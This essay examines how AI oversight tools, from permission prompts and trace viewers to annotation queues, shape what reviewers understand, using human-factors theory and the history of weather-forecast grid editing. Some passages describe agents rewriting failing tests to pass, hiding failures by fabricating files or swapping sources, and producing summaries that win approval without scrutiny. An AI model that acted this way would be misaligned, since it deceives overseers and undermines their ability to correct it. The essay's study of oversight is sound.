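# How oversight tools shape what human reviewers understand about AI behaviour

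## What review tools show and what reviewers need to understand

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check, approve, correct or monitor what an AI system does, and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. AI agents have made oversight harder. These are programs built around a language model that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages, and choose each step based on the last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, in practice, most of the burden of oversight falls on the people who use these products.

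A review tool is any interface through which a person, the reviewer, checks, approves, corrects or monitors what an AI system does. Reviewers rarely watch the system itself. They look at a screen that somebody designed, which shows only part of the system's activity. With such a tool, a reviewer can correct the system's mistakes or find out why it made them. The difference between the two mattered before AI agents existed, when computers took over part of the work of pilots and weather forecasters.

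### The main kinds of review tool

A permission prompt stops an agent before a single action and asks a person to allow it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the strictest ordinary setting, the agent reads files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The reviewer sees the proposed action and can allow or refuse it. A related screen presents a whole plan, which the reviewer can accept, send back, or rewrite in a text editor.

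Neither screen shows the reviewer much about what the agent will do next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer described approving an action with one expectation and watching the agent do something else. Permission prompts are also becoming rarer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on most subscription plans a second model would check actions instead of the user, partly because users were approving 97% of prompts.

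Trace viewers show the record of an agent's steps, stated reasons and results, which a reviewer can follow live or read afterwards. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the interface elements of 22 agent systems into six patterns, one of which is visible thoughts, plans and actions. The viewer in Datadog's *Annotation Queues*, a guide to the company's monitoring software, lays the steps out as a tree. The reviewer can open each step to see its inputs, its outputs, the outside programs the agent called and the intermediate reasoning it wrote, alongside the results of automatic checks.

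All this information can still leave out what a reviewer most wants to know, which is why the agent acted as it did. Feng and colleagues warn that the benefit of displaying reasoning depends on whether it is faithful to the process that produced the action. Mitchell and colleagues go further, saying that it can be impossible in practice to determine why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. Length is also a problem. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but consequential errors in a verbose step-by-step display.

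Nobody can read every trace, so many teams use queues of flagged cases. LangChain's manual *Use annotation queues* explains how to set a rule that sends any run matching a filter, such as an error or a low user score, to a human reviewer. Datadog's version samples up to 5% of the matching traces and holds at most 1,000 records. The reviewer labels the cases in the queue, for instance with "hallucination" for made-up content. Datadog also encourages reviewers to note patterns across traces and lets them pull up every trace with a given label, so they can begin to investigate. But reviewers may never see a case that matched no filter, such as an agent's mistake that looks like a success and draws no user complaint.

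Monitoring dashboards show overall patterns rather than individual cases. The dashboard in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) is meant for organisations that run thousands of agents at once, and it charts system health, bottlenecks, anomalies and where people most often have to intervene. A reviewer might learn from such a chart that refusals doubled on Tuesday, but they could not learn why from the chart alone. The chart mainly helps them decide where to look.

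Finally, some tools provide screens for rating or correcting outputs. Weights & Biases' *Review items in an annotation queue* describes a typical one, which shows a single item at a time, with the model's response in one pane, a form with preset fields in the other, and a button to submit and move on. The company tells reviewers that they "do not need to understand the underlying model or tracing system". This is sensible because a doctor or a lawyer can then judge answers without learning how the project works, and anyone who wants the full trace can open it with one click. LangChain lets reviewers rewrite an output into a corrected example, or shows them two outputs side by side and asks which is better. When several people review the same item, they can see each other's comments but not each other's scores.

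An engineer may later study all these ratings and work out what is wrong with the model, but that doesn't help the reviewer understand the system.

In practice, products mix these kinds. Datadog's queue, for example, opens onto a trace viewer. A reviewer's experience depends on which part of the product they use most.

### Causal mental models and output editing

A causal mental model is a person's working idea of what makes a system behave as it does, good enough to predict new cases and explain errors. It does not need to include the arithmetic inside a neural network. For example, "It treats every invoice without a purchase number as a duplicate" is a good piece of a causal mental model, if it is true. A causal mental model is different from situation awareness, which is understanding what is happening now and what will happen next, though each helps with the other.

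Output editing means correcting a system's output without finding out why the system produced it. It can be hard for an observer to recognise, because a reviewer who knows what caused an error may make the same correction as one who doesn't.

In an invented example, a shop lets an AI agent decide 1,000 refund requests. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the agent has misread the rule and counts from the date of the order. It therefore wrongly refuses 40 requests (4%) from customers whose parcels were slow to arrive, and makes no other errors.

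Suppose a reviewer draws 100 of the 1,000 requests at random, checks each against the policy and corrects the errors. On average the sample will contain 100 × 0.04 = 4 errors, though most samples would contain between two and six. That leaves about 36 errors in the other 900 requests, however carefully the reviewer reads the sample. If the next 1,000 requests resemble these, they will contain about 40 more errors.

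Suppose a reviewer asks what the same four errors have in common. All four are refusals, and all four parcels took weeks to arrive. The reviewer guesses that the agent is counting from the wrong date, searches the whole batch for requests that came more than 30 days after the order but within 30 days of delivery, and finds all 40 errors. After correcting them, the reviewer can rewrite the agent's instructions so that it handles the next batch correctly.

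The example favours searching for causes because all 40 errors share one. If they had 40 unrelated causes, finding one would fix only one request. Random sampling is also useful because it gives a fair estimate of the error rate and can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. But AI systems apply the same instructions and learned habits to many cases, so it is at least reasonable to look for errors with a shared cause.

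The two reviewers also need different things from their tools. The reviewer correcting the sample needs to see only each request, the agent's decision and the policy. The reviewer looking for the rule needs to see both dates, compare the errors side by side, and search the 900 requests outside the sample. A screen that presents one request at a time may show the dates but offer no way to compare errors or search the other requests.

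### Three tests of understanding

Corrections may not reveal whether a reviewer understands a system. The most direct test is to ask the reviewer to predict what the system will do with a new case, which researchers call forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which takes the idea from Doshi-Velez and Kim, has users estimate an AI's output from a case's attributes and any explanation that comes with it. The choice of case matters because an easy request would get the same prediction from reviewers whether or not they understood the system. A more useful case would be a customer who ordered 35 days ago and received the parcel 20 days ago, where someone who knows only the shop's policy will predict a refund and someone who understands the agent will predict a refusal.

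A second test is whether the reviewer can name the cause of an error. People are good at producing plausible stories, so the answer needs a check that does not depend on how convincing it sounds. One such check is to fix the supposed cause and see whether the error goes away. If the agent really counts from the order date, correcting that instruction and rerunning the 40 requests should turn the refusals into refunds. If it doesn't, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

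The third task is to say what would change if an input changed. For example, the agent would pay the customer above if the order date were 25 days ago and everything else stayed the same. In *Rules or Weights?*, users do the reverse, altering an attribute themselves to try to change the AI's answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this kind of question into a score for explanations. People read a model's explanation of one answer and then infer from it how the model would answer related questions. The score, which the paper calls simulation precision, is a simple fraction:

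precision = predictions that match the model's actual answers ÷ related questions for which the explanation implies an answer

A score alone doesn't show whether an explanation helped, because people might have predicted just as well without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer to it and a changed input, and predicts the model's answer to the changed input. The predictor then sees the explanation as well and predicts again. Any gain in accuracy is the explanation's contribution. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers.

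These papers set out to grade explanations, but their design is easy to adapt to review tools. If a trace viewer or dashboard replaces *e*, the same comparison measures how much the tool adds to a person's ability to predict the system.

### Why accuracy, speed and confidence are poor substitutes

Organisations more often have figures for the accuracy of reviewed decisions and for reviewers' speed and confidence, but none of these is a good substitute for the three tests.

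Accuracy depends on both the reviewer and the system. In the refund example, a reviewer who approves all 1,000 decisions unread will finish with 96% of them correct. A reviewer who ignores the agent and decides every request afresh might get nearly 100% correct without learning about the agent. People can even get good results with a system's help while understanding less. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their comprehension of the code. Their advantage largely disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent.

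Speed is an ambiguous measure, because a reviewer may be quick either from knowing exactly where this agent tends to fail or from having stopped reading. Counting cases per hour also makes investigation look bad, at least at first, because a reviewer who spends a morning working out the date rule closes almost no cases in that time.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they use and then surveyed 115. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, while 73.0% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. These were different people answering in different settings, so the gap doesn't measure overconfidence. But 62.6% of the survey respondents also expressed doubt about actions their agents claimed to be taking, so at least 35% of the sample both claimed full understanding and expressed doubt. Someone can understand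 how a tool generally works and still doubt its reports, but "full understanding" evidently covered less than the phrase suggests. Several interviewees said they understood the outputs they could observe but not the underlying process.

### Does the tool decide?

One reviewer fixes about 4 errors, while another can fix all 40. Does the review tool determine which kind of reviewer a person becomes, or do training, workload and incentives matter more?

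A small study gives some reason to suspect that the way a tool presents an AI's work affects how people review it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on a printed stack of 82 student answers. Most of them started grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but blamed the formatting of the answers for a return to "old habits of grading exams".

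When the groups then sketched their own tools, all of them sorted or grouped the answers, and two deliberately left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test. One of the design ideas was a display that immediately shows the overall effect of changing the grading scheme. In the refund shop, this would be a screen for correcting the refund rule instead of a single request. The designs were only paper mock-ups, so they don't show whether using such tools would help anyone understand the AI better.

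In other cases, the problem seems to lie with the organisation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, describes several. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff had the power to override the system and, in the EDPS's account, enough understanding to do so. Many processed the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A better screen alone would probably not have changed that.

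Oversight often fails for several reasons at once. Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could overrule it. The advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to judge, but this case doesn't show how much the presentation contributed.

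The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. A review tool can supply the first two, but the others depend mostly on the employer. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) likewise asks for organisational practices and training alongside technical safeguards. That seems like sound advice, but it leaves open which of these matters most. To find out, researchers would have to change only the screen, keep the reviewers and their training, caseload and targets the same, and then give the reviewers the three tests instead of counting the cases they closed.

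## Theory: situation awareness and losing track of an automated process

That kind of experiment needs a theory of why the screen would matter. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have offered one since the 1980s, drawn mostly from control rooms and cockpits.

### Three levels of situation awareness

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. At level 1, perception, an operator notices the relevant facts, such as the position of a valve or the altitude of another aircraft. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands what those facts together mean for the operator's goal. At level 3, projection, the operator anticipates what will happen next. Each level depends on the ones below it. A pilot who misreads the altimeter will probably misjudge whether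 the aircraft is too low and where it will be in a minute.

In Endsley's account, mental models connect the levels of situation awareness. Operators use them to decide where to look, work out what separate readings mean together, predict what will happen next, and fill in facts they haven't observed. They use a wrong model in the same ways, so an experienced person can be confidently mistaken.

Suppose the refund shop asks a coding agent to repair the program that counts 30 days from the order instead of from the delivery. A plain action log of this invented run might read:

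1. Ran the tests: 212 passed, 3 failed.
2. Read the refund program.
3. Changed four lines of the refund program.
4. Ran the tests: 214 passed, 1 failed.
5. Changed one line in the test file.
6. Ran the tests: 215 passed.

The log supports perception well because it is short and complete, and the numbers are easy to find. Comprehension is harder because step 5 has at least two readings. The failing test may have had the old date rule built into it, in which case the agent was right to change it. Or the test may have caught a remaining bug, perhaps with orders that arrive in two parcels, and the agent changed the expected answer to make it pass. The six-line log would be the same in both cases. To choose between them, the reviewer needs to see the changed line, know the shop's policy and know roughly what the test was for.

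The reviewer's projections depend on that choice. If the agent rewrites inconvenient tests, it will probably do it again, and the shop will keep refusing some valid refunds while every test passes. If the agent changes only outdated tests, the final 215 is good news. The log gives no reason to prefer either forecast. To make one, a reviewer would need a causal mental model of this agent, perhaps built up from earlier runs.

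Without such a model, a reviewer may look no further than the last line. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In Endsley's model, goals matter too, because they direct attention. Someone who wants the repair finished by lunchtime will look for "215 passed", while someone responsible for the refund policy is more likely to examine step 5. Users of coding agents often have both the deadline and the responsibility.

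### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Twelve years before Endsley's paper, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation tends to take this kind of knowledge away from the people who need it. Most of her examples come from process plants, such as chemical works, where operators had begun to supervise computers instead of running the process by hand.

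The argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks may not form a sensible job, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. Usually, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over an automated process requires practised control. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the results, since a strange reading could mean that the plant is faulty or that the last adjustment was clumsy. The handover also tends to come when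 something has already gone wrong, when controlling the process takes more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on their ideas about it and seeing whether they work. People don't retain classroom teaching without practice. The automated plants of the time seemed to be relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Weather forecasters later raised the same worry.

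Operators who are controlling a process also keep track of its current state. This knowledge consists less of raw readings than of the predictions and decisions they have already made. It takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to build it and must act on very little information.

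Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An industrial plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers traditionally tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For the same reason, a click on a permission prompt is weak evidence that the reviewer was paying attention.

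Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer takes more factors into account and works faster, so the operator can't verify each step in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had found inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That holds for decisions that are as hard to check as to make, but it seems too strong as a general claim, because checking is often easier than doing. For example, a reviewer who could never have found a bug may still be able to confirm that the repair works.

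The final irony is that the people who supervise the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most training. Suppose a reviewer checks ten runs a day by an agent that goes badly wrong once in 200 runs. The reviewer will see a serious failure about every 20 working days. If a better version fails once in 2,000 runs, the gap grows to 200 working days, or most of a year. The shop benefits greatly from having fewer failures, but its reviewer gets almost no practice with them.

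*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later through case studies from three fields, and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### How an operator falls out of the loop

The loop in "out of the loop" is the cycle of control, in which a person looks at a process, decides what to do, acts, and looks again to see the result. Automation takes over the deciding and acting, and Bainbridge's points imply that the person then gets worse at looking, even though looking is the only task left to them.

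An operator about to open a valve has a reason to read the pressure gauge, but loses that reason once a computer operates the valve. Manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing it in other variables. A person who makes no decisions also makes fewer predictions, so has less to compare with what actually happens. Over months, knowledge of how the process works fades too. Reliable automation makes these problems worse, because a long run of correct behaviour gives people good reason to look less often.

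Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. If a tank has a slow leak, an automatic controller may keep the water level steady by adding more water, so an operator watching the level sees nothing wrong until the leak is too big for the controller to compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI agents often conceal failures instead. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents did this by substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or by fabricating files.

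When the failure becomes visible, the operator notices it late, needs time to work out what is happening, and then acts with skills weakened by lack of practice. How much this matters depends on the process. An operator in a nuclear plant may have only seconds, while a reviewer reading finished code can take all afternoon and undo the change if it turns out badly. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. In much AI review, the slow loss of knowledge is therefore probably a bigger danger than having to take over quickly.

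Automation doesn't always push people out of the loop. In one study Bainbridge reviewed, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things.

Overseeing AI differs from monitoring a chemical plant in that developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired reviewer may approve any explanation that reads fluently, and that training on those approvals could produce agents whose summaries are even easier to approve without scrutiny. They present this as a risk and do not measure it.

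Endsley has also extended the theory to AI. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening and be able to take over. *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists further problems. As a system learns and adapts, a person's mental model of it can become outdated. More capable AI tends to be more opaque, which makes its limits and biases harder to recognise. When a system communicates naturally, people become worse at judging how far to trust it. The article also described AI as still not very intelligent. That description now looks outdated, but the other problems don't depend on it, and most of them should grow as the systems improve.

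### Ecological interface design

One remedy, suggested by Bainbridge, is to give people a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Another is to change what the display shows. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, set out a method for this called ecological interface design. The name comes from the psychologist James Gibson's ecological approach to perception, which holds that animals directly see what their surroundings allow them to do.

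Vicente and Rasmussen objected to control rooms that gave every sensor its own dial. To illustrate the problem, they imagined someone tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. The person can't see the shoe and has only 15 gauges, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. It would be hard to tie a bow this way, and even harder to notice that a lace had snapped.

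Their method starts from the system and what it is for, rather than from a list of the operator's tasks. The designer describes the same system at five levels:

- its purposes, such as supplying water at a certain temperature
- the laws or priorities that govern success, such as the conservation of mass and energy
- general functions, such as heating and storing water
- the components and their settings
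- the components' layout and appearance

An operator can look up a level to see why something is there and down a level to see how it works. Faults spread upwards. For example, a leak in a tank reduces the stored water, which upsets the balance of mass and energy and eventually puts the system's purposes at risk. An operator who sees that a purpose is at risk can follow the same links down to the leak.

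The designer then draws these relations on the screen so that operators don't have to remember or calculate them. Where possible, operators should also be able to act on the drawing itself, for instance by dragging a marker to open a valve.

### Two displays of the same process

Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated the method on DURESS, a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two heated tanks. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from each.

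An ordinary display for this plant is a diagram of the pipes and tanks. It gives the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, and each tank's volume, outflow and temperature. The ecological display adds the flow through each part of the pipework and drawings of the water and heat entering, stored in and leaving each tank. If an open valve becomes blocked, both displays still show it as open, but the ecological display also shows that no water is flowing through it.

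A drop in temperature is a harder case. The temperature of a tank follows from a simple equation:

temperature = heat in the tank ÷ (volume × density × specific heat)

For water, density and specific heat hardly change over this range, so what matters is the heat divided by the volume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first tank holds 50 litres at 40 °C. Measured in litre-degrees, its heat is 50 × 40 = 2,000. Then the temperature falls to 36 °C. Here are two possible causes:

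- The heater is failing and the heat has dropped to 1,800, which gives 1,800 ÷ 50 = 36.
- A valve has let in an extra 12.5 litres at 20 °C, which adds 250 units of heat and gives 2,250 ÷ 62.5 = 36.

An operator who looks only at the temperature could turn up the heater in either case and, with luck, get back to 40 °C. Like output editing, this corrects the result, but the operator still doesn't know whether the heater or the valve is faulty.

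The ordinary display includes the volume, so a careful operator could work out the cause by remembering the equation and doing the calculation while water flows in and out. On the ecological display, a slanted line connects the heat scale to the temperature scale, and its slope depends on the volume. If the slope has changed, the operator should look at the water; otherwise, they should look at the heat, where the drawing separates what the heater supplied from what came in with the water.

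Vicente and Rasmussen had not yet tested their prototype display when they published this. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) trace the approach's spread from process control and power generation to medical devices, cockpits and air traffic control. Their own work concentrates on steering and planning rather than finding faults, because when something breaks in flight, crews reconfigure the aircraft if necessary, find somewhere to land and leave further diagnosis to the mechanics. Reviewers of AI systems may sometimes be right to deal with the immediate problem and leave further diagnosis to others, provided that somebody does it.

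The method also needs a designer who knows what constrains the system. Water obeys the conservation of mass, but nobody has comparable equations for why a language model edits a test. A designer could still display the constraints of the work itself. In the shop's coding run, the screen could show the refund policy next to the changed line and mark that the agent had altered a test just after failing it. The reviewer would then understand the situation far better. It is less clear whether they would also learn how the agent behaves, because the display describes only the agent's surroundings.

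The display will also lack anything the designer failed to foresee. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that operators have to trust the designer's choice of what to display. In the shoelace example, a reading of the tension in the lace would reveal the break, but no one had thought to include it.

Bainbridge had warned seven years earlier that operators might learn little about a process from a display that takes no effort to read, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. Vicente and Rasmussen, by contrast, thought that operators who could see the constraints would learn them through experience, though they still wanted training for faults that operators had never encountered.

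### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), argued that human factors relies on everyday ideas presented as science. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people relax too much around reliable automation. They objected that researchers replace one such label with another instead of breaking it down into things they can measure, that no observation can prove these concepts wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

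The complaint applies to situation awareness. Saying that a reviewer missed the edited test because they had lost situation awareness is circular when the only evidence of that loss is that they missed the test. This explanation also implies that the reviewer is at fault. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

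Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three concepts and rejected the charge that the concepts are unfalsifiable. They argued that researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from task performance.

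Endsley's own technique avoids this circularity by measuring situation awareness separately from failures. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The answers can be scored even if nothing has gone wrong in the simulation, so the experimenter can then test whether people with poor scores handle later failures worse. If they don't, that is evidence against the theory.

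This seems to me-too critics of accident reports only half an answer, since nobody freezes the screens before a real accident.

In an investigation after the fact, "lost situation awareness" may add little to "did not notice". The case for the concept is much stronger in experiments, where researchers can measure awareness before the failure it is supposed to explain. *Situation Awareness*, Wickens's 2008 review of Endsley's 1995 articles, found that others had applied the concept to training, error analysis and design. This shows that the concept is useful to practitioners, but a folk model could also be widely used.

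A later exchange concerned who or what has situation awareness. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to another article by Dekker, argues that Dekker tacitly assumed only one approach to the concept. As its subtitle puts it, "it is systems not people that lose situation awareness". This idea is useful for thinking about review tools. If the screen never showed the line that the agent changed, the reviewer had no awareness of it to lose, and the fault lies in the combination of agent, screen and reviewer.

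*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's term "irony" to the field of human factors itself. Human factors engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability and try to control it through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet few of those measures would work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. A review form with preset fields could prevent this kind of adaptation if a reviewer notices something odd and has nowhere to record it.

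### What the theory predicts about review tools

The theory is worth having only if some results would count against it. The predictions below assume that all else is equal.

1. Adding purposes, constraints and the links between steps to a plain log should help reviewers explain errors and predict new cases. It should help much less with recalling what the agent did, which the log already covers. If reviewers with the plain log predict the agent just as well, the extra information isn't producing the understanding that the theory promises.

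2. Reviewers who make some of the decisions themselves should notice failures sooner, and diagnose them better, than reviewers who only approve the agent's decisions. If the two groups do equally well, the out-of-the-loop mechanism is weak or absent in AI review.

3. With the same tool, reviewers should catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. The theory would be wrong on this point if they caught the same share at one failure in 2,000 runs as at one in 20.

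4. A reviewer who first sees a run when a permission prompt appears should judge the proposed action less well than one who has followed the run from the start. Extra time to study the history should narrow the gap. Some actions, such as deleting a customer database, are alarming without any history, so a fair test would use actions that are safe in one context and harmful in another. If there is no gap even then, running knowledge matters less than Bainbridge thought.

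5. A display of constraints should still help with faults that its designer never anticipated, because the constraints continue to hold. If it helps only with the faults the designer had in mind, it is working as an elaborate alarm.

Theorists disagree about whether an easy display helps people learn. Bainbridge suspected that it might teach them less, while Vicente and Rasmussen expected it to teach them more. Researchers could test this by having one group work for several weeks with an ecological display and another with plain readings, then taking both displays away and asking everyone to predict how the system will handle new cases.

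## The historical case: how weather forecasters came to edit grids

Weather forecasters went through a much larger change of display than the one in that experiment, though a far less controlled one. In the early 2000s, forecasters at the US National Weather Service stopped typing their forecasts and began altering maps of numbers, a practice known as grid editing. Software first filled in the maps from guidance, which is the output of weather models and of the statistics that correct them. The forecaster's job came to resemble a reviewer's, since the software now supplied a draft and the forecaster decided what to change.

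### Typing the forecast

For years the service's main product was the zone forecast, a short plain-English description of the next few days' weather across several counties. Forecasters studied the observations and guidance, decided what they expected and typed it up, then typed much of the same information again for mariners, firefighters and emergency managers. Glahn and Ruth wrote in *The New Digital Forecast Database of the National Weather Service* (2003) that typing speed had essentially limited what an office could produce.

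The deadlines for the typed products also largely determined when forecasters' shifts began and ended. *Navigating Across Lake Paradigm*, by Dellicarpini and Vallee, reports that most offices since the 1970s had run three eight-hour shifts, with at least two forecasters on duty at all times, usually one for the public forecast and one for aviation.

When forecasters typed their forecasts as text, one might write "occasional rain" where another wrote "showers", and a reader couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the weather or only about the wording. Scott and Proton argue in *The Necessity of a Coherent, and Consistent Forecast Methodology* that this vagueness had kept differences between forecasters' methods from mattering much. It also makes the old typed forecasts poor evidence of how well their writers understood the weather.

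### From guidance to published forecast

The replacement was the Interactive Forecast Preparation System. Its main component was the Graphical Forecast Editor, a program for displaying and changing grids. According to Nelson, Howieson and Amburn (2002), the office in Tulsa, Oklahoma, began issuing all its basic products with the system in March 2001. *Training for the NWS graphical Interactive Forecast Preparation System (IFPS)* (Motta, White and colleagues, 2004) dates the start of graphical forecasting across the service to the fall of 2003.

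Each grid holds the values of one weather element, such as temperature or wind, across an office's whole area at one time. Its squares were to be no more than five kilometres wide. Forecasts covered seven days, hourly at first and then every three or six hours, so the number of grids grew quickly. Roberts reports in *Examples of Graphical Forecast Editor Use in Operations During 2003* that an office's database held around 1,000 grids at any one time.

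A forecaster began by filling the grids. *Improving Temperature Verification Results Within the IFPS/GFE Framework* (Maglaras, 2004) describes the typical procedure for temperature at the Albany, New York, office by 2003. The forecaster loaded a model's temperatures and adjusted them for terrain height. A program then moved the grid's values closer to the forecasts for individual weather stations from Model Output Statistics (MOS), a method that corrects a model for local conditions using past relationships between its output and observed weather.

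Forecasters could also start from the previous official forecast and change only what needed changing. The Albany office recommended this at first because reviewing hundreds of grids took so long. But forecasters often made few changes to a forecast for a distant day as that day approached, even though better guidance had arrived. In September 2002 the office told its staff to start from fresh guidance instead.

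The forecaster then edited the grid, either by drawing on it with a pencil tool or by running a "smart tool", a small program that calculates new values for all or part of it. Some smart tools only raised or lowered the numbers, while others calculated one weather element from another, such as snowfall from total precipitation. Forecasters wrote many of these programs themselves. LeFebvre, one of the editor's developers, reported that by October 2002 forecasters and developers had posted 187 smart tools and longer procedures to a shared library.

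Roberts collected a week of computer logs from each of five offices. Four tools accounted for about 90% of smart tool use: one smoothed values, one raised them, one lowered them and one set them to a chosen number. This count exaggerates the amount of output editing, because a sophisticated tool can change a whole grid in one run, while correcting the edge of a valley by hand may take a dozen small adjustments.

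The order of the edits mattered too. In Mobile, Alabama, forecasters first drew where and when they expected rain or other weather. They then adjusted the chance of precipitation and the cloud cover to match, and edited temperature, dew point and wind last. Medlin (2003), in *Tips for Preserving Meteorological Consistency in Gridded Forecasts*, explains that cloud and evaporating rain cool the air, so a forecaster who has drawn a long wet day should also lower the temperature. Medlin told forecasters to enter as many hourly temperatures as they comfortably could before letting the software interpolate the rest, to limit its "'non-meteorological' vices".

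Then the forecaster had to reconcile the grid with those of neighbouring offices where they met. If one office expected 70°F on its side of a county line and its neighbour expected 62°F on the other, the national map would show an abrupt change at the line. The editor could display both offices' grids together, and forecasters could discuss the difference by chat. A central computer also compared the edges and alerted the offices when a gap exceeded an agreed limit. As a last resort, it could calculate a compromise.

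Glahn and Ruth hoped that these conversations would make forecasts more accurate, and they wanted offices to agree on how the weather would evolve before anyone edited a grid. But forecasters could remove a cliff more quickly by smoothing it. Roberts found that they often used the smoothing tool alongside the display of neighbours' grids, which suggests that they were blending the edges before publication. If two offices disagreed about when a cold front would arrive, smoothing would remove the cliff without resolving the disagreement.

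Finally, the forecaster published the grids, and software generated the text, including the scripts for weather radio. The forecaster could revise the forecast by changing a few numbers and letting the software regenerate every product. Glahn and Ruth called this "nudging" the database.

### One temperature edit

Scott and Proton, who worked at the Anchorage office, describe a forecaster who decides that the temperature in one area is too high and lowers it with a smart tool. This leaves the temperature at some points below the dew point, the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture starts to condense. Air temperature can equal the dew point but cannot be lower, so the forecaster runs a checking tool, which removes the impossible values.

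In a hypothetical example, the guidance for one grid square at 6 a.m. gives a temperature of 62°F and a dew point of 58°F. The forecaster lowers the temperature to 56°F, and the checking tool then lowers the dew point to 56°F. The software now detects no errors in the grids, which describe completely saturated air.

Whether that is a good forecast depends on why the forecaster wanted a lower temperature. Perhaps the sky will be clearer than the model predicted, and the ground will lose more heat overnight. The air could then cool to its dew point and become saturated, so the forecaster should consider fog. Or perhaps a cold front will arrive earlier than the model predicted. The air behind it might be much drier, with a dew point of, say, 45°F, and the wind should shift as well.

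| | Temperature | Dew point | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guidance | 62°F | 58°F | 87% |
| After the edit and the automatic correction | 56°F | 56°F | 100% |
| If a front brings drier air | 56°F | 45°F | 67% |

As with the water tank, the same temperature can have two different causes, and each requires different changes to the rest of the forecast. A forecaster who had the front in mind would also need to change the dew point, the wind and probably the cloud and rain, for several hours before and after 6 a.m. The editor allowed these changes but didn't prompt the forecaster to make them.

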